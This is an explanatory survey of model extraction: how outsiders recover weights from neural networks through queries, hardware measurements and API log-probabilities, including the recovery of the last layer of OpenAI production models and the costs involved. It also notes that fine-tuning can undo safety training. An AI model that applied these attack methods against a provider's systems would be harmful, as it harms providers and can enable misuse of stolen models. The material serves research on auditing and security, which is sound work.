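# Recovering and inspecting the weights of closed AI models

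## What model weights are and why outsiders cannot see them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe, called the architecture, for combining those numbers with whatever a user types. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. After that the weights don't change, and every answer depends on them. RAND, an American research institute, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the architecture therefore has, for most purposes, a copy of the model.

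The company that develops a leading model, called its provider, usually keeps the weights private. The public uses the model through an API (application programming interface), which accepts inputs and returns the model's outputs. Some outsiders may attempt recovery, which means working out some or all of the weights from outside. Researchers usually call this model extraction or model stealing. Others may seek inspection, which means examining the weights with the holder's consent or because the law compels the holder to allow it.

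### A model with nine weights

A small network might have two inputs and three neurons, A, B and C. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the results and adds a bias, another learned number that also counts as a weight. A and B receive the inputs and replace any negative total with zero. C receives their results, and its total is the network's output.

| Neuron | Weight on first number | Weight on second number | Bias |
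|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −1 |

When the inputs are 2 and 1, neuron A computes 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Neuron B computes −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0 = −1, which becomes 0. Neuron C computes 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 − 1 = 0.5, which is the output. When the inputs are 1 and 3, A's total is −2, which becomes 0, B's total is 2, and the output is 3.

The nine weights were the same both times, but the numbers in the middle changed from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 2. These are the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. An outsider sees neither the weights nor the activations, only that 2 and 1 gave 0.5 and that 1 and 3 gave 3. Sending one input and receiving one output is called a query. Under favourable conditions, researchers have recovered small networks of this type exactly, using only queries.

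### From text to the next word

A large language model does arithmetic of this sort with billions of weights. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers and mixes in information from other tokens. The length of each list, called the hidden dimension, stays the same from layer to layer and is in the thousands in large models.

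At the end, the model multiplies the last list by a final block of weights to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", the hidden dimension is only 2, the last list is (1, 2), and the model knows three tokens.

| Token | Its weights in the final block | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1, 1 | 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 | 70.5% | −0.35 |
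| sofa | 0, 1 | 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2 | 26.0% | −1.35 |
| moon | −2, 1 | −2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0 | 3.5% | −3.35 |

The software converts logits to probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each result by their sum, 28.5. It then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

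The last column is the natural logarithm of the probability, which is the form APIs usually report. Each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, here 3.35, so the differences between tokens stay the same. Anyone who sees the log-probabilities therefore knows the logits up to that constant.

Users can sometimes adjust the logits without seeing them. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes two such controls. Temperature, a setting between 0 and 2, controls how random the choice of token is; at 0.5, the probability of "mat" would rise to about 88%. Logit bias adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token. A bias of 5 on "moon" would raise its probability from 3.5% to about 84%.

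### What comes back through an API

The weights are stored on computers the provider owns or rents. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that for a product like ChatGPT to work, users' requests have to reach the infrastructure that hosts the weights. The computers there process the user's text and send back an answer, but in an ordinary exchange they don't send the weights.

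Closed models return little information to users. In OpenAI's example for GPT-6.2 Astra, the user asks for a one-sentence hello. The response contains a short greeting, the model's name, the reason it stopped, a few bookkeeping fields, a token count (19 in, 10 out) and an empty field for log-probabilities. Where a model supports log-probabilities, a user can request them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of tokens or more.

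Many newer models do not support log-probabilities or logit bias. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message indicating that reasoning models do not offer log-probabilities, though one developer still got some from GPT-5.1. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, lists log-probabilities, logit bias and temperature as unsupported for reasoning models of the o3 generation. Anthropic runs an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but it ignores any request for log-probabilities or logit bias, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

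These small settings determine which methods an outsider can use. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents a way to find the purpose of a model's fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) by comparing next-token scores before and after. This requires only the tokens' ranking, so log-probabilities work as well as logits. But if an API returns only the top five tokens, the lists from before and after fine-tuning may share few or no tokens, which makes them hard to compare.

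### Four kinds of access

Researchers have names for how much of a model someone can see. The terms below follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which took the first three from security and software testing and added the fourth.

| Access | What it includes | In the three-token example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending queries and seeing outputs, nothing more | The word "mat" |
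| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as token probabilities or selected activations | Also the 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5% |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and the architecture | Also the list (1, 2), the six final weights and everything before them |
| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the model: code, training data, documents, logs, internal test results | The texts used in training, and the developers' notes |

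Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside-the-box access is separate from these three. A person can have a full set of weights and know nothing about the training data, or read every internal memo without ever running a query.

The categories are less settled than the table suggests, especially grey-box access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the term for a partial view of the model's internals, such as logits, log-probabilities and some activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe the typical grey-box investigator as a firm that has built a service on another company's model. The firm holds the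 logs, the prompts and the records of what the system did, but sees none of the model's internals. In the table's terms, it has black-box access to the model plus some outside-the-box material. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box.

The classification of fine-tuning varies even more. Casper and colleagues count the right to fine-tune a model on one's own data as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues count it as outside-the-box. The disagreement is only over terms, but it means readers learn little from a statement such as "the auditors had grey-box access" without a list of what the auditors could see.

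### Secret weights and unreadable weights

People call a model a "black box" either because its weights are secret or because weights are hard to interpret, even for someone who has them all.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run, show the second problem without the first. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) names Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of at least partial openness. In April 2025 data used by the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses). Anyone with enough disk space can open such a file and look at any weight, but will see only a number like −0.0173, with no label to connect it to a fact, a rule or a habit of speech. Even in the nine-weight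 network above, a reader cannot interpret the 3 in neuron C without knowing what neuron A responds to, and a large model has billions of weights that depend on one another in this way.

A model can also be simple but secret. A lender might score loan applicants with a formula of a dozen weights and treat the formula as a trade secret. If the lender disclosed it, outsiders could answer most questions about it in an afternoon.

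The weights of a leading closed model are secret, and an outsider who obtained them would still struggle to interpret them. A court order can require the provider to disclose the weights to the other parties in a case, but it cannot make the numbers intelligible. For investigators with full white-box access, Dehghantanha and Homayoun list explaining the findings to a court as the main difficulty in reporting. Even the provider's own staff, who have the weights, must do research to learn why their model behaves as it does.

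Unreadable weights are nonetheless well worth stealing. A thief has no need to interpret them, since running them is enough.

### Why providers keep the weights secret

The first reason developers keep weights closed is commercial. OpenAI describes weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. It says developers may want to protect these files because they embody the algorithms, data and computing resources used to make them. A competitor with the files would have the product without most of the expense. Companies have also become less open about data and architecture to keep a competitive advantage, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with grey-box access might work out design details, such as the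 hidden dimension, from log-probabilities.

Providers also cite the risk of theft. Weights cannot be kept offline, because the model has to be online to be useful, and OpenAI describes the machines that host them as a target for hackers. In its 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training a new base model for over a month while it strengthened its protection against weight theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). It also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

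The misuse argument is that a provider loses control over how a model is used once it releases the weights. A provider that runs the model itself can filter requests and close the accounts of abusers, but it can do neither for a copy on someone else's machine. Whoever holds the copy may also be able to remove the model's trained-in refusals. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures built into large language models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which broadly favours openness, concedes that even well-meant openness can undermine safety without some means to monitor misuse and respond to it.

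Companies have sometimes argued that nobody needs to look inside their AI systems. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs against outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote the remark, call it unsubstantiated.

These are all reasons not to publish the weights or let a competitor have them, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse an examiner who works under a confidentiality agreement on the provider's premises. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think companies can probably manage the risk with safeguards that other industries already use.

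### A rival, an auditor, a plaintiff and a regulator

The rival is another AI company that wants the weights or, failing that, a model that does the same job. It doesn't need an explanation of how the weights work. Nobody will give it access to them, so it has to use the same API as every customer.

An auditor wants to know whether the model is safe or whether the provider's claims about it are true, but usually comes by invitation and sees only what the provider chooses to show. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators often had only black-box access through an API, seldom for more than a few weeks before a launch, and rarely if ever received model internals.

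A plaintiff who claims that a model caused harm, perhaps by refusing a loan or reproducing a copyrighted book, needs evidence of how it happened. Asking the model is a poor substitute for that evidence because, as Casper and colleagues note, the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. The plaintiff can instead rely on the law of evidence, above all discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other disclose material.

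The regulator acts for the public and may have statutory powers to demand documents or access, but it can still start from a weak position. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's standard example of a black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident, with only the model's inputs and outputs and no standard procedure for getting more from the provider. A regulator that does obtain the weights also needs computers able to run them and staff who know how to study them.

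## Exact recovery of weights from small networks

A rival company with only API access to a model can try to calculate the model's weights from its answers. Researchers have done this for small networks in the laboratory, in one case with every weight correct to within about two billionths. Published claims of recovery are hard to compare because some refer to a near-perfect copy of the weights and others to a copy that only does as well as the original on a test.

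### Grades of recovery

The strictest grade is an identical set of weights, with every number in its original place. An outsider can't be sure of achieving this even for the nine-weight network in the previous section, because swapping neurons A and B, along with C's two weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

| Neuron | Original network | Reordered network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −1, bias 0.5 | −1, 1, bias 0 |
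| B | −1, 1, bias 0 | 0.5, −1, bias 0.5 |
| C | 3, 2, bias −1 | 2, 3, bias −1 |

Eight of the nine numbers are different. For the inputs 2 and 1, A now gives 0 and B gives 0.5, so C computes 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, the same output as before. For 1 and 3, the output is still 3. The two networks agree on every other input because C adds the same products in a different order. The neurons in a layer of 256 can be reordered like this in more than 10^500 ways.

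Rescaling has the same effect. If we double A's three numbers and halve the 3 in neuron C to 1.5, no output changes. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, list these symmetries and a few others, such as merging two neurons with the same weights, and point out that no black-box method can detect them. An outsider can therefore reach at best the second grade, weights that are equal up to symmetries, which is enough for anyone who just wants to run the network.

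A third grade, functional equivalence, concerns the outputs and allows a stated error. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, define it with two numbers, ε and δ. Networks *f* and *g* are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if, for an input *x* drawn from that set,

Pr[ |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

For example, if ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the outputs may differ by more than 0.001 on at most 1% of inputs. The choice of inputs matters, since two networks may give similar outputs on photographs but different outputs on random noise.

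The loosest standard for a copy is accuracy on a task. If a network sorts 95% of a set of images correctly and a copy also scores 95%, the copy meets this standard even if the two get different images wrong. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, distinguish accuracy from fidelity, which is agreement with the original's answers, including its mistakes. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, aims for accuracy or fidelity, which are both looser standards than exact recovery of the weights.

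High fidelity is poor evidence that someone has recovered a model's weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two small networks, using some data from inside the originals. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 new inputs, but the researchers explain that many different sets of weights would agree equally well. Outsiders who see only the top label can't determine even the last layer's weights. In the three-token example, "mat" would still have the highest logit if every logit were doubled or increased by 5.

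### Why ReLU networks leak their weights

A and B are ReLUs (rectified linear units), neurons that replace a negative total with zero. Their effect on the output is easy to see if the second input stays at 0 and only the first input, *x*, varies.

| Value of *x* | Neurons with a positive total | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | B | −2*x* − 1 | −2 |
| Between −1 and 0 | A and B | −0.5*x* + 0.5 | −0.5 |
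| Above 0 | A | 1.5*x* + 0.5 | 1.5 |

The output follows a straight line, bends at −1, where neuron A switches on, and bends again at 0, where B switches off. At the first bend the slope changes by 1.5, the weight leading into A (0.5) times the weight leading out of it (3). At the second it changes by 2, the product of B's two weights without the minus sign. An outsider can't see the neurons but can see where and how sharply the output bends, which depends on their weights.

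With more inputs, the bends become boundaries that divide the input space into regions, and the network is exactly linear inside each region. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) maps the 18 regions of a network with two inputs and five hidden neurons (those between the inputs and the output layer). Boundaries from the first layer are straight, but those from later layers bend wherever they cross a boundary from an earlier layer. Researchers therefore have to work out the layers in order, and a mistake in one layer causes errors in the next.

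Researchers also can't tell from a bend on which side of it the neuron is switched on. They therefore recover each neuron's signature, which is its weights up to an unknown multiple, and then find the sign of that multiple. A positive multiple is harmless, like the doubling of A above, but a negative one can change the network's output. For example, if A's three numbers and the 3 in C all changed sign, the inputs 2 and 1 would give −1 instead of 0.5. Trying every combination of signs in a layer of 256 neurons would take 2^256 attempts, more than any computer could finish.

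Carlini and colleagues argued in 2020 that recovering a network's weights is a code-breaking problem. A block cipher, the standard tool for encrypting data, alternates linear steps that involve secret numbers with fixed nonlinear steps, as a neural network does. Cryptographers design ciphers to withstand an attacker who can choose the inputs, while engineers design neural networks to be accurate. Recovery is much harder for an attacker who cannot choose the inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Blum and Rivest that even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits a fixed list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, which means that no known method does this efficiently in every case.

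### The record with numerical outputs

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 100,480 weights that recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. It had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The recovery took about three million (2^21.5) queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25 (about 3 × 10^−8) on any permitted input. Networks with more hidden layers were much harder to recover, and the largest of these that they recovered had about 4,000 weights.

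Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their method on a network with 1.2 million weights, but they recovered only the signs, one for each of its 2,048 neurons, and took the signatures as already known. The network had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their efficient method for determining the signs took about half an hour on a 256-core computer.

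Foerster and colleagues drew attention to this gap and then ran signature and sign recovery together. Recovering the signatures was the slow part, while the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time in larger networks. Their full recovery of a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 weights took 98 minutes. Their method also stalled in deeper networks. When Liu and colleagues ran it on the fourth layer of an eight-layer network, with the first three layers supplied, it found 6 of 16 neurons in 36 hours.

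Liu and colleagues traced the problem to two faults in the signature method, which supplied too little information about deep layers and confused neurons in one layer with neurons in later ones. After correcting both faults, they recovered nearly all of two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, using only queries and an ordinary desktop processor.

| Work | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries and time | What the experiment recovered |
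|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,480 | 3 million queries, under an hour | The whole network |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 of 256 neurons | 1.2 million | About 30 minutes on 256 cores | Signs only |
| Foerster and colleagues | 2 | 16,721 | 98 minutes | The whole network |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 of 8 neurons | About 25,000 | About 930 million queries, 19.5 hours | 99.9% of the weights that affect the output |

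The 99.9% figure is for the CIFAR-10 network, and it is high largely because almost 98% of that network's weights connect its 3,072 inputs to the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the third to eighth layers, the share of weights recovered was between 90% and 95%. The few missing weights affected the output for about a quarter of inputs, mostly because of a single weight in the fourth layer. On the other 73% of inputs, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's. By the definition above, δ was about a quarter, compared with zero for the 2020 recovery.

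The number of queries needed seems to depend far more on depth than on the number of weights. The shallow network of 2020 took about 30 queries per weight, and this one took about 37,000. Wider layers are also harder to recover. When Liu and colleagues doubled the width of the layers to 16 neurons, the recovery failed at the seventh layer, where they found only 12 of the 16 signatures, and those imprecisely. They name rounding errors as the main remaining obstacle, even though the network calculated with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits.

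### Recovery from labels alone

Many image classifiers return only a label, such as "dog" or "car", so an outsider can't measure changes in the slope of the output. But the surface separating "dog" inputs from "car" inputs is made of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a neuron's boundary, so even labels reveal some information about the weights.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reported the first recoveries of this kind, from very small networks. Recovering one with 75 weights and four hidden neurons took about 160,000 queries. The time grew exponentially with the number of neurons, which made the method impractical for larger networks.

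Later the same year, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reported recovering 935,370 weights from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. The paper also argued that the time and number of queries grow only polynomially, meaning in proportion to some fixed power of the network's size. Doubling the network might then multiply the work by eight or sixteen, whereas adding a single neuron can double the work of an exponential method.

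The experiment was less complete than the headline number suggests, because a full end-to-end implementation was left to future work. Liu and colleagues add that the fourth layer was unusually easy because it narrows from 256 neurons to 64.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that extraction takes polynomial time. An attacker can recover a neuron's weights only when the neuron switches on or off, and the polynomial estimate assumes that every neuron does so reasonably often. They trained 20-layer networks on images of digits and clothing and measured how often each neuron switched. The rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth. If the weights of a neuron that is almost always on are missing, the errors carry over into every later layer, so a single such neuron can stop the recovery. Neurons that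 are always off don't cause this problem, because they add nothing to the output.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their method could fail, but expected this to be rare in normally trained networks. The measurements by Ito and colleagues are better evidence on this point, at least for deep networks, because they come from trained networks with good accuracy. The disagreement is limited, since the polynomial estimate may well hold for shallow networks whose neurons all switch often. Ito and colleagues also offer a remedy, which infers the effect of a stuck neuron from the layer after it. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the stuck neurons stay stuck, which in practice is nearly always. It is functionally equivalent with a tiny δ, though it may not have the same weights.

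### Other activation functions, convolutions and attention

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, extended weight recovery from plain ReLU networks to PReLU networks, which shrink negative totals by a factor learned in training instead of replacing them with zero. This change defeated one earlier method of finding signs, which depended on negative totals having no effect, and weakened another. But the output still bends where a total crosses zero, and the team recovered MNIST networks with between 31,000 and 40,000 weights, using two to four million queries. Their method also worked when the network returned only its few highest probabilities.

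*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) drops the usual assumption that the outsider knows the architecture. It covers convolutional networks, which slide a small grid of weights across an image. Each neuron in such a network takes input from one patch of the image, so its weights for the rest of the image are zero. The pattern of zeros shows the size of the patch and how far it moves at each step. The method recovered the architecture exactly for every network tested, both from raw outputs and from labels.

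Language models rely on attention, the operation that mixes information from different tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an outsider can exactly recover the weights of a single unit, or head, of a simplified form of attention. The proof uses *d* + *d*² queries for an input width of *d*, or about a million for a width of 1,000, because each answer can serve as one linear equation in the unknown weights.

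The other result is that queries can't always determine the weights of several heads side by side, because different weights can produce exactly the same outputs on every input. For instance, if two heads attend to the same tokens, the output depends only on the sum of their contributions, so an outsider can't tell how much each head contributes. Real language models have many heads in every layer, so recovering their exact weights would need extra assumptions about their structure, although a functionally equivalent copy might still be possible.

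### Why the assumptions fail for a deployed language model

The record for recovery from numerical outputs depends on assumptions that Carlini and colleagues listed in 2020. The outsider knows the architecture, can enter any numbers and sees the complete raw output. The network calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and uses only ReLUs. Carlini's team expected later work to relax most of these assumptions and considered only the restriction to ReLUs fundamental. They have proved partly right, in that other teams have since managed without raw outputs or without a known architecture. But those were separate experiments on small networks, and a deployed language model meets none of the assumptions.

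Providers of leading closed models seldom publish their architecture. An outsider could guess it from open-weight models, but a wrong number of layers or heads would make the equations meaningless. The method for convolutional networks doesn't help, because it relies on patterns of zeros found only in convolutions. Researchers have recovered only a small part of commercial language models, including the hidden dimension and the last layer.

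The need to choose inputs freely is a bigger problem. The experiments change an input by a tiny amount and watch the output, but a chatbot accepts only text. Each token stands for one fixed list of numbers, and a user can't enter a list halfway between "cat" and "dog". In the nine-weight network, if the second input is 0 and the first can only be −5 or 5, the outputs are 9 and 8. A user can't tell from them whether there are bends between the two inputs, or where.

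Language models also return at most a short list of log-probabilities, and often none, instead of their raw outputs. Work by Chen and colleagues suggests that partial scores might be enough in principle. Without scores, an outsider would have to use the label-only methods, which assume that the same input always gets the same label. A language model's tokens are partly random, so the outsider would have to repeat each query many times to find the most likely token, unless the interface allows a temperature of 0.

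Language models also use coarser arithmetic, commonly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.001. In 64-bit arithmetic, the gap is roughly four trillion times smaller. Rounding in a 16-bit network can wipe out the small differences that researchers use to calculate a slope. It also turns straight lines into tiny steps, with false bends everywhere. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that existing black-box methods don't apply to the larger 16-bit image networks in their study.

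These methods also rely on finding the bend in each ReLU. Llama, Qwen and many other open-weight language models instead use smooth activation functions, which have no such bend, and closed models probably do too. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say their method doesn't extend to smooth functions. Attention would cause the same difficulty even in a model with ReLUs, because it multiplies activations by one another, so the output is no longer piecewise linear.

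Even if these problems were solved, recovering the weights of a large language model would take too many queries to be practical. Liu and colleagues needed 930 million queries to recover about 25,000 weights, which would take almost three years at ten queries a second. A large language model has billions of weights in dozens of layers.

### Measuring the hardware

A computer's power consumption varies slightly with the numbers it processes. Since the 1990s, researchers have used measurements of this variation to extract secret keys from smart cards, and more recently they have tried to extract the weights of neural networks the same way. The method requires physical access to the machine, so cameras, drones and cars that carry a model on board are possible targets, but leading closed models run in data centres that customers can't enter.

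Earlier studies recovered only a few weights, mostly from the first layers. In 2026, Qaiss and colleagues asked whether the approach could work for a complete trained network. They simulated an unrealistically good case, in which the outsider gets noise-free readings. Even then, exact recovery of a simple network can take more than 150,000 recorded runs, while recovering the key of AES, a standard cipher, takes fewer than ten.

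They give two reasons for the difference. A cipher scrambles its data thoroughly, but a network discards information, so the numbers in later layers vary less and reveal less. Rounding also lets several candidate weights produce the same result, so there is no way to choose between them.

An approximate copy is much easier to get. When Qaiss and colleagues aimed only for similar accuracy, an eight-layer image network took 5,000 noise-free runs and an 11-layer one took 20,000. Even 200,000 weren't enough for a 21-layer network. The number of runs needed grew exponentially with the number of layers but depended little on the number of weights. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million runs, and exact recovery of a whole network with such noise remains unsolved.

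## What the public interfaces of commercial language models have revealed

The methods that recover small networks start at the inputs and work forward one layer at a time, which fails on a chatbot that accepts only text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from the outputs instead. They used OpenAI's API to recover the last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 each. This was the first recovery of weights from a production language model, meaning one that a company sells access to. An earlier method could extract a private last layer only if the rest of the model was public.

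The last layer is the final block of weights in the three-token example above, the one that produces the logits.

### Why the outputs reveal the hidden dimension

In the three-token example, the hidden dimension was 2, and the last list (1, 2) gave logits of 3, 2 and 0. Other texts would produce other lists.

| Last list | Logit of "mat" | Logit of "sofa" | Logit of "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
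| 3, 1 | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In every row, the logit of "moon" is three times that of "sofa" minus twice that of "mat". This holds for any text because the model computes all three logits from only two numbers. An outsider who saw only the logits would notice after a few queries that the third can always be calculated from the other two, and could conclude that the hidden dimension is 2.

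Large models have the same property. The logits are *Wh*, where *h* is the last list and has *d* numbers, and *W* is the last layer and has one row per token and *d* columns. The outputs can therefore vary in at most *d* independent directions, whatever the input. In the smallest model of Meta's original LLaMA family, *d* is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each output is a list of 32,000 logits. Once an outsider has collected 4,096 independent outputs, every further output is a weighted sum of those. Log-probabilities work nearly as well, because they differ from the logits only by a constant within each output.

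Rounding errors blur this pattern, so researchers look for the point where the contribution of each further direction drops sharply. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, the result was within 1 of the true hidden dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because at its usual precision the model uses only 757 directions.

Some commercial APIs let users combine log-probabilities with logit bias. This was enough to work out the complete list of logits, which no commercial API returned directly.

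### Why the last layer remains ambiguous

If the earlier layers of the three-token model replaced the first number in the last list with the sum of both numbers, the list (1, 2) would become (3, 2). A different last layer could then give the same logits.

| Token | Original weights | Logit from (1, 2) | Alternative weights | Logit from (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| sofa | 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 2 |
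| moon | −2, 1 | 0 | −2, 3 | 0 |

The two versions give the same output for every text, so an outsider cannot tell them apart by querying the model. The same is true of any other reversible way of mixing the numbers in the list. An outsider therefore recovers *W* multiplied by some unknown *d* × *d* matrix. Researchers call this recovery "up to a linear transformation". For a hidden dimension of 4,096, that matrix has about 16.8 million unknown entries, compared with 131 million weights in the layer itself. Much more stays unknown than in small ReLU networks, where recovery leaves little undetermined beyond the order and scale of the neurons.

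Carlini and colleagues proved that queries can reduce the ambiguity but not remove it in any common type of language model. Most models rescale the last list to a standard length before the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that this puts the lists on a sphere and the logits on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid, whose shape rules out every mixing except rotations and reflections. About half of the unknown entries then remain. Carlini and colleagues had an efficient method only for the cruder version, which doesn't narrow down the mixing.

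They also suggest that rounding might help an outsider identify the right mixing. Providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and in principle just one mixing would put every weight on a permitted value. There is no known efficient way to find that mixing in general.

### Results and costs

Carlini and colleagues studied five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
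|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered hidden dimensions were exactly right. The researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, and did not do so for the other three models in order to protect their weights. Their summary puts the cost for GPT-3.5-turbo at under $2,000, which matches the table's figure for the instruct version, but the figure for the chat version is four times as high. Recovering ada's last layer took fewer than 20 million queries, and recovering that of either GPT-3.5 model would have taken up to 400 million.

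The team checked the two recovered layers by applying the best-fitting linear transformation and comparing the result with the real weights. The typical difference was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the tests on open models, random weights differed from the real ones by about 0.02.

This result is precise but covers only a small part of each model. In a model with 7 billion weights, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 = 131 million weights, or about 2% of the total. The other 6.9 billion stay secret. The share shrinks as models grow. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model, with a hidden dimension of 8,192, it is 0.4%. No one can generate text with the last layer alone, because the earlier layers turn a text into the list of numbers that the last layer takes as input.

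### Why the method stops after one layer

The method works because only one step separates the last layer's output from what the user sees. That step converts logits to probabilities, and taking a logarithm undoes it. Nonlinear steps, such as the ReLUs in the nine-weight network, hide the earlier layers.

A single nonlinear step can break the counting argument. Suppose a layer computes one number *x* and passes on the pair (*x*, −*x*). All such pairs lie on one line, so an outsider who saw them could tell that they come from a single number. If ReLUs then replace negative values with zero, an *x* of 3 gives (3, 0) and an *x* of −3 gives (0, 3). These pairs point in independent directions, so an outsider using the same count would wrongly infer that the layer had computed two numbers.

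Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, so the final total combines contributions from every layer. An outsider who has recovered the last layer can work out this total for any text, but not what each layer contributed.

In a web post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers asked whether the method could extend to an entire model and answered "Probably not", or at least not directly. They hoped new methods would do better.

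Later work has studied layers before the last one but has not recovered their weights from a commercial model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* shows that when an earlier layer has a narrow nonlinear bottleneck, the pattern of last-layer vectors can reveal the bottleneck's width, which is another measurement of size. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that queries can determine the weights of a single simplified attention head, but they say their analysis has no immediate implications for real systems.

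### A second team and the size of GPT-3.5-turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They used nearly 6,000 outputs of GPT-3.5-turbo, at a cost of under $1,000, to measure its hidden dimension at between 4,600 and 4,650. They suspected that this was too high, since any faulty outputs would add false dimensions. Because developers traditionally choose powers of two, they guessed that the true figure was 4,096.

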